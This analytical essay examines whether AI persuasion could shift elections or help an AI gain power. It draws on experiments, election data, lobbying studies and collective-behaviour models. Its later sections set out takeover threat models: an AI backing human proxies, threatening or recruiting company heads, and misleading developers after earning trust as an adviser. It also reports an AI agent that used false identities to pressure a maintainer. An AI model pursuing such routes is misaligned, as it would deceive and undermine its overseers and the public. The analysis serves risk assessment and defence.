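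Keeping a record of what works on one person may be of limited use to an AI assistant. Suppose the effects of ten arguments on him vary by 1 point, while his answers to the same question vary by 10 points from day to day for unrelated reasons. The assistant would need to try each argument about 100 times for its estimates to have a correlation of 0.7 with the true effects. That is about 1,000 trials, or nearly three years at one a day, and he would be tired of the arguments by then. The assistant could learn much faster by pooling results from millions of users, but it would then mostly learn what works on people in general.

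An assistant could also learn from what its user tells it, and existing experiments are least informative about this case. Suppose two employees have each noticed a safety problem at work and are deciding whether to report it. One is afraid of losing his job, and the other thinks nobody would listen. A promise to keep his name secret might persuade the first and have no effect on the second. For such decisions, the effects of different arguments may vary by far more than 1 point, and a person who has confided in an assistant for months may have told it exactly why he is hesitating. If the standard deviation of the effects were 5 points and the assistant's predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the actual effects, using the argument it predicted would work best out of ten would gain more than 5 points over an average one. Nobody has run an experiment that could show whether those numbers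 are realistic.

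## Could AI reach enough people to move a population?

Researchers pay participants in AI persuasion experiments to talk to the AI, so the experiments measure how persuasive it is once people are listening. In real life, the AI also has to get people to listen. The number of people it persuades is the number it contacts, multiplied by the share who respond and by the share of those who change their minds. If the change has to last, the count includes only those who stay persuaded.

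### The price of a voter's attention

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) used this reasoning in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* to compare chatbots with ordinary campaigning. They followed the political scientist John Zaller, who pointed out that voters must receive a message before they can accept it.

Two survey experiments with about 10,400 people in total measured acceptance of persuasive messages. In the first, some participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing that undocumented immigrants should pay the same college fees as other residents of their state. Others discussed the question with a chatbot. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. In the second experiment, real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds were about as persuasive as a chatbot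 across three issues.

To find out what it costs to get people to talk to a chatbot, researchers advertised one on Meta's platforms and priced conversations on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The cost of persuading a voter is the cost of reaching one person divided by the lasting effect on that person.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect (points) | Cost per persuaded voter |
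|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements | $3.68 | 5 | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta advertisements offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 | $48 |

Running the AI cost only about five cents per conversation. Making it free would have lowered the cost of the first Meta campaign from $74 to $73 per voter, whereas making it twice as persuasive would have halved that cost.

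The chatbots look cheaper than the YouTube advertisement mainly because Chen and colleagues sharply reduced the advertisement's effect but not the chatbots'. They asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive in real life, and used the lowest answer, 1%, because real campaigns usually have such small effects. With the median answer, 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per voter, much less than the chatbots. Chen and colleagues also counted a change of opinion on a policy as a vote, which is generous to both methods.

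It was hard to get many people to talk to the chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the Meta advertisement offering $1, only 73 sent the chatbot more than one message. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the advertisement to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would win 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes. The two methods are almost equally effective per person reached because, on these assumptions, only about one in 100 people who see the Meta advertisement has a conversation, which has 100 times the effect of a YouTube advertisement.

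### Three million texts

Some campaigns tried AI conversations on real voters before the US midterm elections of November 2026. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how Vector Political, a Democratic consulting firm, sent over 3 million texts and got over 35,000 conversations between voters and its AI. To estimate the effect, suppose that one person in 25 switches to the firm's candidate and that a third of these switches last a month:

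35,000 × 1/25 = 1,400 switches

1,400 × 1/3 ≈ 470 switches after a month

470/3,000,000 ≈ 0.016% of the people texted

The figure of one in 25 comes from the survey experiment published in *Nature*, not from Vector's campaigns. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) gives it as the share of American participants who went from not supporting a presidential candidate to supporting them. Using the figure here assumes that voters who answer a text are as persuadable as people who signed up for a study, that every conversation was an attempt to persuade them, and that nobody who switched would have done so anyway. The estimate that a third of the effect lasts comes from the same experiments, but it describes average ratings, not the share of people who switched.

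The calculation also assumes that each text went to a different person. If each voter received three, the firm contacted only a million people and the share rises to 0.047%. The number of lasting switches would be higher for candidates whom voters know less well. In Canada and Poland, about one participant in ten switched, and that rate would produce nearly 1,200 lasting switches instead of 470. But if the effect outside a survey were only 14% as large, the 470 would fall to about 65.

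None of these changes makes the total large. At the original rate, texting everyone in an electorate of 100 million would produce about 16,000 lasting switches. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, had about 400 conversations from 23,000 texts. By the same calculation, he would gain 16 supporters, five of whom would still support him a month later.

But the few who reply can become very involved. A partner at Vector told CBS News that 10 to 20% of them keep talking for at least an hour, compared with about six minutes in the *Nature* experiment. He described a woman who told the AI about her parents' racism and said she had never told anyone else. Vector sells this service, so its account needs independent confirmation. Hour-long conversations with willing listeners might persuade far more than one in 25 of them, but fewer than one in 400 of the people texted would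 have one.

### Attention, trust and competition

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay think AI will probably have little effect on elections, partly because people are hard to reach. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), they look back at the national elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half the world's population could vote. Commentators had predicted that AI would cause chaos, but Simon and Altay argue that older influences, including politicians' own lies, mattered far more.

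AI does not increase the amount of attention people have. Campaigns spent $1.35 billion on Google and Meta advertisements alone in the 2024 American presidential election, and an AI's messages have to compete with these and with everything else on a voter's phone. If everyone can produce messages cheaply, the competition increases.

Even people who notice a message may not believe it. Repetition makes claims more believable in psychology experiments, but Simon and Altay say this effect disappears when people distrust the source. For example, repeated false statements by Donald Trump became more believable to Republicans and less believable to Democrats. They also cite an analysis of studies covering 194,000 people in 40 countries, which found that people are good at telling false news from true. Participants more often doubted true stories than believed false ones.

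In a later article, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon predicts that people will learn to discount chatbots they disagree with, as they already do with politicians and newspapers. He worries more that careless use of AI by governments and the media will make people trust those institutions less.

The response to campaign texts supports the argument about attention, but that argument assumes the AI has to approach people. It is much weaker when people approach the AI. Simon and Altay also accept that people change their beliefs quickly when they trust the source. When Queen Elizabeth II died, people believed the news because they trusted journalists to get it right. If people came to trust a chatbot that way, it would not face the difficulties a campaign does.

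### Voters who ask the chatbot themselves

Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that 8% of adults were asking chatbots about the elections, based on a mid-October survey of 5,273 people. Of that 8%, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood on the issues, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to vote, so about 3% of all adults wanted an AI's advice on their vote.

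Other surveys give much higher figures. In a September survey by a foundation for political consultants, about one voter in five said they consulted chatbots on elections and voting, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* cites another in which two in five Americans had used AI tools to search for election information. The surveys asked different questions, and Pew's was specifically about the 2026 elections, so it is probably the best guide to how many people were asking chatbots about them.

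Many more people see AI answers without asking for them. In Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* (2025), 65% of adults said they at least sometimes saw these summaries. Among those who had seen them, only 6% trusted them a lot, but 53% had at least some trust in them.

Chatbots often recommend a candidate if the user talks to them long enough. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat describes a Yale study of about 2,500 people in 35 states who used chatbots at least weekly. Participants asked about the midterms in their own way, and 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. When users asked for a choice without describing their views, only Grok, from Elon Musk's company, recommended candidates with any regularity, in 14% of such conversations. Once users had described their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude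 in 40%.

The study did not establish whether the recommendations changed anyone's vote. Many of them probably confirmed what users already thought, because users had just told the chatbot their opinions. Such recommendations may strengthen people's support or get them to vote, but they won't move a whole population in one direction.

In the last four days before the election, researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy checked how ChatGPT's answers varied with the user (CITP Blog, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). In five states with close Senate races, 160 people asked ChatGPT the same questions from their own accounts, with its memory of past conversations on and off. Two AI models rated each answer's political slant from −3 (towards the Democrats) to +3 (towards the Republicans).

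With memory on, the answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, a very small amount. ChatGPT named a preferred candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The researchers sent fixed questions one at a time, whereas the Yale participants could discuss their views at length. This probably explains most of the difference between the studies.

A week after the election, the Princeton team repeated the test with 167 people, this time asking ChatGPT whom they should have voted for. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) reports that ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers, usually a Democrat. Before the vote, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, an organisation that supplies official voting information, but none did afterwards. The researchers cannot tell whether the change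 in recommendations was caused by the end of the election or by the past tense of the questions.

Personalised slant has little effect on the national result, because it pulls Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. A slant that every user sees could have a much larger effect. In both tests, the AI judges rated ChatGPT's answers to a set of news questions at about −0.9 on average, noticeably towards the Democrats. This does not prove that ChatGPT is biased, because the AI judges may have biases of their own and some accurate news will favour one party. It also does not show that the answers changed votes.

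### If one system leaned one way

Suppose the most popular chatbot deliberately favoured one party in all its answers. *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms*, an analysis by the marketing company Evertune, estimates that 70 to 85% of people who asked chatbots about the parties or the midterms used ChatGPT. If 8% of adults ask chatbots about the election and 75% of them use the same one, that chatbot reaches 6% of adults. The table repeats the earlier calculation, assuming that one person in 25 switches and that a third of the switches last a month.

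| Assumed audience | Share reached | Switch at once | Still switched after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who received Vector's texts | 1.2% | 0.05% | 0.016% |
| Adults, if 8% ask chatbots | 6% | 0.24% | 0.08% |
| Adults, if 20% ask chatbots | 15% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| Adults, if 40% ask chatbots | 30% | 1.2% | 0.4% |

With Pew's figure, the chatbot would win over about 620,000 of roughly 260 million adults, and about 210,000 of them would still support its party a month later. Voters can ask a chatbot on election day, so the share who switch immediately may matter more than the share who still support the party a month later. If everyone who switched immediately came from the other party, the gap between the parties would change by twice their share of adults, or about half a percentage point with Pew's figure and 2.4 points with the highest one. A change of 2.4 points would decide many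 close races, though half a point decides very few.

These figures are probably too high for presidential candidates. The models in the *Nature* experiment had instructions to persuade, and participants held a whole conversation about one candidate. A user who asks where the candidates stand on childcare may read one answer and leave. A chatbot that campaigned openly would also lose the trust that led people to ask it questions.

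But the figures could be too low for less prominent races. NPR spoke to voters who used chatbots mainly to research local candidates, because those candidates got so little news coverage. One man in West Virginia spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. Human campaigns have also had larger effects in races that voters know little about, such as the state Supreme Court race in North Carolina. A political lean in a chatbot's answers might therefore matter far more for a county commission than for the presidency.

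A chatbot could also change an election result without persuading anyone. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports on an October test of seven AI products, in which 5.9% of answers about voting procedures contained errors that could mislead a voter, such as a wrong deadline. If a system gave wrong deadlines only to one party's supporters, it could reduce their turnout. There is no evidence that any system did this, and the errors found so far look like ordinary mistakes.

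Rival chatbots would reduce the effect of any one system's political lean. International Business Times UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a test in which researchers ordered two models to name a candidate in nearly 500 races. Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92% of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97%. The researchers used the versions sold to software developers. The ordinary apps declined to choose when asked the same question. If these preferences did appear in ordinary conversations, they would only partly cancel out, because ChatGPT has far more users than Grok.

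### Years of slightly biased answers

People may use the same AI assistant for years, much longer than the few months of an election campaign. In 2020 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described how persuasive AI could gradually weaken a society's ability to think clearly, without any AI seeking power. He expected campaigns and political movements to use AI to test their messages, choose what appears in people's news feeds, talk to people through chatbots and coach human persuaders. These systems could learn what works from millions of conversations, much faster than earlier propagandists could.

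Kokotajlo thinks selective reporting by AI systems would matter more than outright lies. Political and religious movements would use these systems both to keep members loyal and to win new ones. The movements with the most money and data would have the best tools, so a few large, uniform ideologies might replace many smaller ones. People would then find it harder to notice shared problems, including the danger from AI, and to agree on what to do about them. A takeover could become impossible to prevent long before any AI took control.

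He presents this as speculation. He expects the tools and people's defences to improve gradually, and he gives only a 5% chance that the problem matters more than making AI systems pursue the right goals. But the route he describes has some advantages over a text-message campaign, because feeds and assistants already have people's attention and can repeat a message before its effect fades.

How much would repetition add? Suppose each conversation moves someone's opinion by 3 points on a 100-point scale, and a share r of the effect remains when the next conversation takes place. If every conversation has the same effect, the total approaches

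3/(1 − r)

If people have one conversation a month and a third of the effect remains by the next one, the total is only 4.5 points. If the effect fades at a steady rate, weekly conversations would bring the total to about 12.5 points and daily ones to more than 80. The last figure is not believable, because later conversations must add less than the first as people run out of doubts that an argument can settle. Nobody has measured how quickly the effect of talking to a chatbot shrinks with repeated conversations.

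Evidence from advertising suggests that the effect of repeated messages could diminish fast. Simon and Altay cite an experiment in which more than 1.7 million persuadable American voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, about three a day, with minimal effect. AI may differ from advertising because people can choose to consult it and ask it questions. Years of Fox News may have shifted the vote by several percentage points, but that estimate depends on a model, and the channel had competitors throughout.

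More people also get political information from feeds than from chatbots. Pew Research Center's *What is your civic personality?* reports a survey in which 58% of American adults called social media an important way to keep up with news, and 13% called it the most important, up from 5% in 2022. So a slant in what feeds show could reach most of the population even if few people asked an AI about politics.

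People can notice a chatbot's bias more easily when they have other answers to compare. The Princeton researchers detected differences of about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale using only 160 accounts because they compared two versions of the same answer. A bias that had been in every answer from the start would be harder to identify, since people disagree about what a neutral answer would look like. Users can compare one chatbot with another, as some of the voters NPR interviewed did, but this works only if the systems do not share the bias.

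Kokotajlo's scenario therefore seems possible but far from established. A dominant assistant might shift opinion by a few points over several years, which could matter on a question like AI regulation, where most people have no settled view. A much larger shift would probably require rival assistants to lean the same way and users to keep trusting answers that increasingly conflicted with their own experience.

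Kokotajlo also suggests that the damage might occur within one small community, such as the people working to reduce AI risk. Reach would be much less of an obstacle in such a community. An assistant that a company's staff use every day reaches nearly all of them, whereas a dominant chatbot would reach 6% of adults, based on Pew's figure.

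## How many people must be persuaded to gain power?

Some elections are decided by a few thousand votes, and many rulers owe their position to a small circle of supporters. Crowds have also brought down governments without most people in the crowd changing their opinions. These cases count against the objection's third premise, that taking power requires persuading many people. Under that premise, an AI that won over one company's staff would still be far from power.

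### Elections decided by a few thousand votes

In almost every American state, the presidential candidate with the most votes wins all of that state's places in the Electoral College, which chooses the president. A few voters in the closest states can therefore decide the national result. The table uses margins from National Review (2020) for the 2016 election and from the election analyst Malcolm Mackerras for 2020. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so the number of switches needed to reverse a result is just over half the margin.

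| Election | State | Winner's margin (votes) | Switches needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Michigan | 10,704 | 5,353 |
| 2016 | Wisconsin | 22,748 | 11,375 |
| 2016 | Pennsylvania | 44,292 | 22,147 |
| 2020 | Arizona | 10,457 | 5,229 |
| 2020 | Georgia | 11,779 | 5,890 |
| 2020 | Wisconsin | 20,682 | 10,342 |

In 2016, Hillary Clinton would have become president if 38,875 of Donald Trump's voters in three states, about one in 3,500 voters nationwide, had chosen her instead. In 2020, only Joe Biden's lead in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin separated him from a tie in the Electoral College, WRVO (2020) reported. If 21,461 of his voters in those states, or one in 7,400 voters nationwide, had switched to Trump, the House of Representatives would have chosen the president. Earlier elections also had state races this close, according to Pew Research Center's *It's not just 2020*.

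Even weak persuasion could come close to covering these gaps. If the most popular chatbot favoured one party, it might win over about 0.24% of adults by election day, on fairly generous assumptions. If that share of voters had switched from Biden to Trump, Trump would have won Georgia, which Biden won by a quarter of a percentage point, and Arizona, which Biden won by a third. Biden would still have won Wisconsin, where his margin was six-tenths of a point, and the presidency.

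But nobody knew these margins until after the count. Suppose an election looks even beforehand, and the final gap between the parties could easily be 3 points either way (a standard deviation of 3 points). Moving the gap by half a point would raise one side's chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. A party would pay a lot for that, but it would still have about a 43% chance of losing.

Both parties can see from the polls which states are likely to be close, and they spend most of their money there. An AI would therefore have to persuade more voters than the opposing campaign, which might also have AI tools.

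Winning an election also falls well short of a takeover. A president shares power with Congress, the courts and the states, and voters can remove him after four years. Trump lost the 2020 election and tried to overturn the results in six states, but all six certified them. An AI would also have to control the winner, who would need its help less once in office. Some elected leaders have used their position to end free elections, but they needed police, soldiers and officials to cooperate.

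### Rulers who need only a few supporters

How many people must cooperate depends on the political system. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues, gives a general account called selectorate theory. The selectorate is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a dictatorship, the coalition may consist of a few generals, party officials and relatives. In a parliamentary system with two parties and one seat per district, it can be as small as a quarter of the voters, since a party needs only half the votes in half the districts.

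The theory also explains why members of a small coalition tend to be loyal. Suppose a ruler has $100 million a year to spend on a coalition of 1,000 people, or $100,000 each. A challenger offers them more to change sides, but once in power he can replace them with other members of the selectorate. If the selectorate contains 100,000 people and the challenger chooses at random, each of them has only a 1% chance of a lasting place in his coalition, worth an average of $1,000 a year. The ruler can therefore buy their loyalty for much less than $100,000 each and keep the rest. If the ruler needed a million supporters, the same budget would give them only $100 each, and he would do better to spend it on things they can all use, such as roads.

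The statistical evidence for the theory is disputed. Nobody can count the members of most dictators' coalitions, so Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues estimated the coalitions' size from features of each political system, such as whether the military was in charge. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that important results disappear after a proper adjustment for how democratic a country is. But the basic point that a few people can decide who rules does not depend on those statistics. For example, a small group of conservatives got Hitler appointed chancellor when most voters had chosen other parties.

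The third premise is therefore false as a general claim. A defender can still say that a few powerful people may be harder to win over than many ordinary ones. Members of a dictator's coalition have much to lose by backing the wrong man, and they expect plots and lies. An AI might have to pay or frighten them, and experiments on mass persuasion do not measure the effects of payment or threats.

### What moves officials?

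Officials are hard to study because there are few of them and they seldom agree to take part in experiments. The existing randomised trials involve modest requests, and their results are mixed.

Political donations help people get meetings with officials. In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its local members about a bill to ban a chemical. Those members had all donated to political campaigns, but the group told only a randomly chosen third of the offices. In *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), Kalla and Broockman report that 12.5% of those offices arranged a meeting with the member of Congress or the chief of staff, compared with 2.4% when the request described the visitors as constituents.

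Those percentages represent eight offices out of 64 and three out of 127, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though chance is unlikely to explain it. Donors were no more likely than constituents to get a meeting, but they met more senior people. The experiment provides little evidence about whether access changes policy. Only nine legislators added their names to the bill during the study, the same share in both groups, and Congress never voted on it.

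Meeting legislators in person may not be enough to persuade them. In *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) worked with three lobbyists who gave randomly chosen state legislators information about bills. One, a disabled veteran well known in the legislature, met 22 of his 24 assigned legislators face to face. Legislators publicly supported 13.5% of bills when he briefed them, compared with 16.3% without a briefing. In three further experiments, lobbyists for colleges emailed research to legislators, which also did not increase legislators' public support.

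Other legislators got the same information from a member of the legislature's own staff instead of the veteran, and they supported 26.7% of the bills. Camp and colleagues conclude that legislators trust a neutral insider more than a lobbyist. But two popular bills happened to come up unusually often in the staffer's briefings. Adjusting for this gives an estimated effect of 4 percentage points with a standard error of 3.1, which could easily be chance. Their conclusion rests more on an experiment from the previous year, in which briefings by the same staffer raised support by about 5 points.

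The setting may matter too. For *Social Lobbying* (Grose, Lopez and colleagues, 2022), a lobbying firm invited some California legislators or their staff to a restaurant, asked others for an office meeting, and left a third group alone. It asked everyone it met to support a policy on social media. *When lobbyists and legislators socialize*, the researchers' article in Good Authority, reports that support was over 25 percentage points higher among legislators lobbied socially than in either other group. Camp and colleagues put the effect at 12 points, perhaps because they count invitees who never came. By either figure, a meal worked much better than an office visit. Meals worked least well on legislators whose politics were far from the lobbyist's.

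Advice can also change what officials do, and for much longer than a campaign advertisement changes a voter's opinion. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) studied 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a national convention. They invited a random group to a 45-minute session about research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Between 15 and 24 months later, attending had raised the share of towns using such letters by 10 percentage points, from 32%. About 10 of every 68 mayors who would not otherwise have used the letters did so, a persuasion rate of about 15%. That is several times the highest rate consistent with the evidence on doorstep visits late in an American general election.

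The mayors had good reasons to agree, because the letters were cheap and brought in revenue, and an organisation they already trusted had arranged the session. No experiment has tested whether mayors can be talked into giving up control of their town's budget, and we should not assume that 15% would agree.

Most of these trials also measured the effect of a single contact, as most mass-persuasion studies do. Neither kind of study can show how much influence a chief of staff might have over an official after working with him for twenty years. The evidence that mass persuasion is weak therefore doesn't rule out a trusted adviser having a great deal of influence.

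### When one person's decision starts a riot

Power can also change hands when people act on opinions they already hold. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people deciding whether to riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with a threshold of 0 breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, then the person with a threshold of 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

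If the second person's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends there. The two crowds differ only in one person's threshold, yet a newspaper would probably describe the original crowd as a mob and this one as respectable citizens watching a troublemaker.

The example depends on a very tidy set of thresholds, but Granovetter also found sudden jumps with more natural ones. If the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25, the riot stops at about four people when the standard deviation is 12, but nearly everyone joins when it is 13. Both crowds have the same average threshold, so a survey of average opinion would not reveal the difference.

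The economist Timur Kuran used a similar model to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. Under a repressive government, many people hide what they think, which he calls preference falsification. Each might protest if enough others did, but nobody can see how many others feel the same way. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he applied this to the fall of communism in eastern Europe. In a survey of East Germans soon afterwards, 76% said the revolution had completely surprised them, and 5% said they had expected it a year earlier.

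Professional revolutionaries have also failed to predict revolutions. In January 1917, Vladimir Lenin told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution, but the tsar fell within two months. Kuran adds that revolutions look more predictable afterwards than they were, because once the old government has fallen, people who had been content with it have reasons to claim they always opposed it.

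These models weaken the premise that taking power requires changing many minds, since one person's decision can bring out a whole crowd. But they also imply that a takeover would be hard to plan this way, because the organiser would need to know thresholds that people hide, and a small error could mean that one person is arrested and no revolution follows. The discontent also has to exist already, since the first person's actions make no difference if the other 99 wouldn't riot under any circumstances.

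An AI might know more about hidden opinions than Lenin did. People tell chatbots things they would not say in public, and a company with millions of users could notice that most of them privately agree about something. Telling users this might be enough to change their behaviour. A 2020 study by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that most young married men in Riyadh supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. When the researchers corrected this mistake, the share of men who signed their wives up for a job-matching service rose by 9 percentage points.

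Signing up for a job service is much safer than joining a protest, and more support does not always bring more protesters. Before a 2016 march in Hong Kong, Davide Cantoni and colleagues told some students how many other students planned to go. Those who learned that more students planned to go than they had thought became less likely to go themselves, whereas Granovetter's model would predict the opposite. They apparently felt the march didn't need them.

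A cascade also doesn't determine who rules afterwards. Lenin was in Switzerland when the tsar fell, and a provisional government took over. He gained power eight months later, with an organised party and armed supporters in the capital.

Coordination matters even when the people involved are few and powerful. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that military coups succeed mainly when the plotters convince other officers that the coup is bound to succeed, because most officers want to avoid fighting one another and will join the likely winner. In August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the heads of the KGB and the police, tried to take power. They formally commanded almost all of the country's armed personnel, but the coup collapsed in three days, partly because some units would not move against the crowds defending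 the Russian parliament.

### Backing other people's ambitions

The forum post *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* suggests that an AI could back several ambitious people, and cites Hitler, Lenin and Napoleon Bonaparte as proof that a person can gain enough power for an AI's purposes. It answers the objection that even dictators have to work within limits by arguing that they could still order their countries to build weapons and factories. An AI with that much power could build whatever it needed to stop depending on humans.

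The post's author accepts that most people who aim to take power fail, but argues that an AI could keep trying until a crisis gave it an opening. It could also help cause the crisis, and AI itself may bring mass unemployment or other upheavals. He also doubts that dictators succeeded by luck alone. Hitler and Lenin wrote about their plans years before they carried them out, and he thinks such explicit plans must have helped, because many dictators had them and few other people do.

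That last argument is reasonable but limited. If planners are more common among dictators than among everyone else, planning probably raises a person's odds of becoming a dictator. But it could raise them from one in a million to one in ten thousand and still produce the pattern he describes.

A greater problem is keeping control of the person who wins. In April 1917, the German government let Lenin cross Germany by train on his way home from Switzerland, hoping he would weaken Russia's war effort. Lenin took power and made peace on terms that greatly favoured Germany, but within a year his government was supporting revolutionaries in Germany. The conservatives who made Hitler chancellor also expected to control him. An AI might do better if its proxy depended on it for daily advice, or if it could watch everything he did, but a ruler with an army could also turn to a rival AI.

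One commenter on the post objected that seeking power is a contest against everyone else, so if AI makes everyone more persuasive, more people will compete and power may end up more widely spread. Another reader replied that this assumes the AI helps anyone who asks, whereas the post is about an AI acting for itself. Power could also become more concentrated if a few companies own the most persuasive AIs.

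Another commenter asked what an AI would do with power if it still needed humans to run the economy. It might be in much the same position as a chief executive who persuades people to live by his values. Someone replied that such an AI could convince everyone it was safe, encourage them to build robots that could replace human workers, and take over only when it no longer needed humans. This would give the AI more time, but humans would also have years to discover what it was doing.

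A third commenter imagined a likeable but not especially intelligent AI that makes several talented people fond of it. They trust one another because they all trust the AI, and they work together on its behalf, perhaps by winning over a politician or discrediting the AI's critics. This seems to require less skill from the AI than any other version of the argument. But the commenter observed that the most useful recruits, young engineers and security experts, seem to be among the people least likely to become attached to a chatbot. That is one person's impression, and nobody has good data on it.

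### Winning over the people who build AI

The post's author thinks the heads of AI companies would be the best targets for persuasion, because companies choose leaders who expect AI to turn out well and people tend to think well of what they have made. In his Cold Takes essay, Holden Karnofsky suggests that AIs might instead threaten company heads or political leaders into cooperating.

Other writers expect an AI to gain influence over its developers more gradually, by being a good adviser. Its advice is usually right, and people who ignore it make serious mistakes, so they learn to follow it even when it surprises them. It also summarises their documents and helps their colleagues write reports. If it then misled them on one important question, the false claim would look like all the true ones. Several apparently independent sources might support the claim, though all of them had relied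 on the same AI. The AI would not need to be unusually eloquent, because people would trust it for its record.

Leaders have always had advisers who know more than they do and have aims of their own. Generals exaggerate threats and officials defend their departments, yet governments usually survive this. Human advisers disagree with one another, though, and each advises only a few people, while copies of one AI could advise everyone in a company and give them all the same answer. How serious the risk from AI advisers is depends on whether leaders keep other sources of advice and check what they hear. They may do less of both if checking makes them slower than their competitors.

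The people in charge of a company can't always decide alone. In November 2023, four members of OpenAI's six-person board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days. An AI that had persuaded only those four board members would have failed too, because they had the legal right to dismiss him but could not enforce their decision without the support of hundreds of others.

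An AI's chance of gaining power depends partly on whether it needs particular people or could use any of several. Suppose each person it approaches has a 10% chance of agreeing, independently of the others. If it needs five particular people, its chance of getting all five is one in 100,000. If any one of 50 people would do, its chance of getting at least one is 99.5%.

But some of those who refuse will tell someone. Suppose the AI approaches the 50 people one at a time, one in ten of those who refuse reports it, and a single report ends the plan. Each approach has a 10% chance of success and a 9% chance of exposure, so the AI has about a 53% chance of succeeding before anyone reports it. If half of those who refuse report it, that chance falls to 18%. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent had used false identities to pressure a software maintainer, who refused.

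Companies can therefore make recruitment much riskier for an AI by requiring several people to approve important decisions and by making suspicious requests easy to report. These measures would work less well against an AI adviser that gains influence slowly, because it might never make a request that seems worth reporting.
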